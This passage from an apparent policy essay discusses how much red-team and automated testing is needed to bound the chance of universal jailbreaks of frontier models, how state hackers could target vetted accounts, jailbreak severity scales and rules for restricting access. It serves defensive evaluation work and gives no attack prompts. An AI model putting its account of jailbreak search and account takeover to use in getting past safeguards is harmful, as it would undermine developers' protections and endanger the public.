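But this calculation applies only to people who happen to be in the group. A state can choose its target, and it can use a list of vetted organisations to find one. If a state hacking campaign has a one-in-10,000 chance of taking over any particular vetted account and tries all 50,000 independently, it has a 99% chance of getting at least one. Vetting can therefore protect well against individuals while making a small group of defenders more attractive to spies. Those organisations need strong account security and close monitoring, because their model no longer has the safeguards that would block a thief's requests.

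### How much testing is enough?

A developer that wants to claim protection against a certain tier should test with that tier's budget. If testers find no universal jailbreak in T hours, the highest plausible rate of discovery is about 3/T per hour, by the same reasoning as FAR.AI's lower bound. An equally skilled attacker who works for t hours would then have at most this chance of finding one:

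1 − e^(−3t/T)

The table applies the formula to the 1,000 hours of Fable 5's bounty programme. The attackers roughly match RAND's first four tiers in staff and time.

| Attacker | Hours of work | Highest plausible chance after 1,000 hours of testing | Hours of testing without a find needed to get below 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 person for a week | 40 | 11% | 1,100 |
| 1 person for five weeks | 200 | 45% | 5,700 |
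| 10 people for four months | 5,800 | nearly 100% | 165,000 |
| 100 people for a year | 174,000 | nearly 100% | 4.9 million |

As a rule of thumb, testers have to search without success for about 28 times as long as the attacker will. The bounty programme is therefore reasonable evidence about an individual who tries for a week, but almost none about a criminal group. The figures in the third column are upper limits, so the true chances could be much lower, but they could be higher for attackers who are more skilled than the bounty hunters. AISI's early progress suggests that specialists are more skilled. When testers repeat each other's ideas, their combined hours also overstate how much they have searched.

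No bounty programme is likely to reach 165,000 hours, but software can search much more. FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 came from testing 1,000 random candidates, and it rises in proportion to the number tested. Raising it to $1 million, the upper limit for a crime syndicate on RAND's scale, would take about 70,000 candidates. At FAR.AI's cost per candidate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, that would come to roughly $350,000, which a large developer can afford. OpenAI probably spent even more on its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which used 700,000 GPU hours, or $1.4 million at an illustrative $2 per hour.

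A larger search still covers only the techniques in the toolkit, so the developer should also test adaptive attacks with the same budgets. The most useful result to publish would be the success rate in each domain at, say, $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million, with the number of accounts each attack used. If the search finds nothing, the developer should publish the lower bound and the method behind it, because "no universal jailbreak found" could describe a weekend of testing or a million-dollar search.

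Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes a team with millions of dollars, so evidence of protection against that team would have to come from tests at the upper end of this range. Even the largest test gives little assurance against a state, so the developer has to rely more on limiting what the model can do for any customer.

### When should a developer withdraw a model?

All developers expect some jailbreaks, so they need to decide in advance which ones would justify restricting access. The June dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed standard. Anthropic has since published details of the draft severity scale described earlier, on which each level is several times as serious as the one below.

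On this scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores zero, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have scored high, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would presumably score zero as well, since weaker models could reproduce it. That result is sensible, though the company that wrote the scale also lost access to its models.

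The scale's comparison with existing tools helps a developer decide whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawal achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This comparison is less suitable for judging the overall danger, because as open models improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower score even if attackers do more damage with it. The threshold for novel weapons avoids this problem by comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. A developer needs both comparisons, the first to decide what to do about its own model and the second to notice that the whole industry's models have become more dangerous.

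Under the draft scale, developers respond to jailbreaks by patching them rather than withdrawing the model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A withdrawal rule could build on this by requiring the developer to restrict access if a novice can use a jailbreak to get dangerous help that no other public model gives, and the developer can't fix it within a set time. The deadline might be a day or two for hacking, where attacks can follow within hours, and longer for biology, where a novice needs months to act on the answers.

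A developer can restrict access to a model without shutting it down. Fable 5 can already send every request on a topic to a weaker model, as it did with most biology at launch. Doing the same for cybersecurity would have contained a far worse jailbreak than Amazon's without cutting off people who use the model for accounting or translation. If classifiers can't recognise the topic reliably, the developer can limit access to vetted users, and withdraw the model only if that fails.

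### Who has to wait?

Vetting favours established organisations. A large software company has lawyers, certificates and contacts at the developer, while a volunteer who maintains an important program may have none of these. A start-up may also have to compete with a larger firm that already has the stronger model. The June suspension added a national bias, since the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American.

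Developers can reduce this advantage by judging applicants on what they protect instead of their size, publishing the criteria, and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. Anthropic planned to let cybersecurity organisations apply to its programme, which is fairer than choosing partners privately. The general release also helps, because more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in Anthropic's early data never fell back to the weaker model, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. But it doesn't help security start-ups much, because the safeguards restrict the work they do.

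Vetting can also delay defenders. At launch, Anthropic meant Fable 5's classifiers to allow secure coding, patching and analyzing attacks, but to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic said it expected to block such work until it had better ways to limit access to known good users. Attackers can use open models without waiting for approval.

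Still, releasing a model early to a few defenders is better than releasing it to everyone at once if those defenders maintain software that everyone uses. When Glasswing's members fix a flaw in a browser or an operating system, people without access to Mythos Preview also benefit once they install the update. This argument is weaker for a company's private systems, which nobody at Glasswing will test.

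How long the delay can last depends on how quickly open models catch up. Measurements from 2026 show them about four to seven months behind in hacking, so attackers could expect an open model as capable as Mythos Preview between August and November. Fable 5 arrived two months after Mythos Preview, early enough to give ordinary programmers a head start over attackers, but a penetration tester who still lacked access in November would have had no head start.
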